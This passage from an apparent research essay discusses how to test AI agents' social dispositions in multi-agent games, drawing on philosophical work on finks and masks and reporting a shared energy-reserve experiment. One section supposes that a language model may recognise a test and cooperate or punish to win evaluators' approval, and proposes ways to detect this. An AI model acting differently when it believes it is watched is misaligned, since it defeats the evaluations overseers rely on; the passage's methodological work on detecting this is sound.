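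Each agent is also tested on only a small part of the suite. Melting Pot's games differ in what players see and can do, so an agent trained for one game cannot play another. Researchers train separate agents for each of more than 50 games, and the 250 scenarios average about five per game. Only scenarios that contain free-riders can support a claim about free-riders, and Clean Up has just one with bots that never clean. Results from the whole suite can support a general claim about a training algorithm, which is what Melting Pot was designed to assess, but they provide much less support for a claim about a particular agent.

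The argument suits a language-model agent better because such an agent can enter every game. Smith and colleagues used 14 held-out scenarios, which they acknowledge cover only a small part of the situations that agents may encounter. Scores varied widely among these scenarios, and in one the average approached 90% of the maximum. A good average doesn't support a claim about a general disposition unless the same response recurs across scenarios.

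### When the test changes or hides the disposition

In 1994, the philosopher C. B. Martin objected to defining a disposition by what would happen in a test, such as calling a glass fragile if it would break when struck. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so anyone who tests the wire by touching it will wrongly conclude that it was already live. A device that worked the other way would make a live wire go dead when touched, so the test would remove the disposition it was meant to detect.

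An agent that keeps learning during a test can gain or lose a disposition. An unconditional cooperator, for example, may learn to defect. Another agent may begin by punishing free-riders, then learn to stop because punishment never changes a constant free-rider's behavior. An experimenter who looked only at the final episodes would call this second agent tolerant, even though it would have punished a new free-rider at the start of the test.

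David Lewis argued in 1997 that a thing's disposition depends on what it would do if it kept the relevant internal property it has now for long enough to respond. Freezing an agent's weights before the test creates almost exactly this condition. Freezing more copies during the test also shows how quickly experience changes the disposition.

The result for the first frozen copy remains useful if the owner also freezes the agent before using it. Gleave and colleagues describe freezing as standard practice for safety-critical systems, because further training could introduce new faults. If the agent keeps learning, how quickly its response changes may matter more than its initial response.

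Freezing does not help with what philosophers call a mask, which leaves a disposition in place but prevents its effect. A glass packed in padding is still fragile, even if it does not break when dropped. Similarly, a prompt that tells a language model to be polite may stop it from confronting a free-rider. The experimenter has to find and remove the mask.

### Recognised games and recognised tests

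Piche and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma so that their language models would not simply repeat textbook advice. An experimenter could check whether such a disguise changes a model's behavior by testing the model with and without it.

Another version could keep the familiar wording but change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, lowering the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 points to 2 makes cooperation the better response to a cooperator. A model that still defects against a constant cooperator, on the grounds that defection always earns more points, is probably relying on what it has read about the original game.

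Even when a prompt doesn't name the game, anonymous players, numbered rounds and a table of points make it look like an experiment, and a partner that defects every time may strengthen that impression. The model might then cooperate or punish because it expects evaluators to approve. To check for this, the experimenter can place the same incentives in an ordinary task, such as several agents sharing a computing budget that one of them keeps exceeding. Separate copies of the model can then judge whether each transcript comes from a test. If the model punishes free-riders only in transcripts that its copies identify as tests, the result may not carry over to ordinary use. This comparison cannot prove that recognizing the test caused the difference, because the realistic tasks also differ from the bare game in other ways.

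Behaviour can also change outside a test simply because conditions are different. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same language model share a renewable energy reserve. They instructed each agent to keep its own electricity service running. They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and changed only how fast the reserve refilled.

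All three models preserved the reserve when their total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 20%, all three drew too much, and within five to seven rounds the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued their own future supply enough.

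The experiment had no planted free-rider, but it shows that a test under one set of conditions could be misleading. Someone who had seen these models only with a plentiful reserve might have called them restrained. A free-rider planted in that version might also have done too little damage to give the others a reason to respond, so a test of whether they tolerate free-riding would have to include scarcity.
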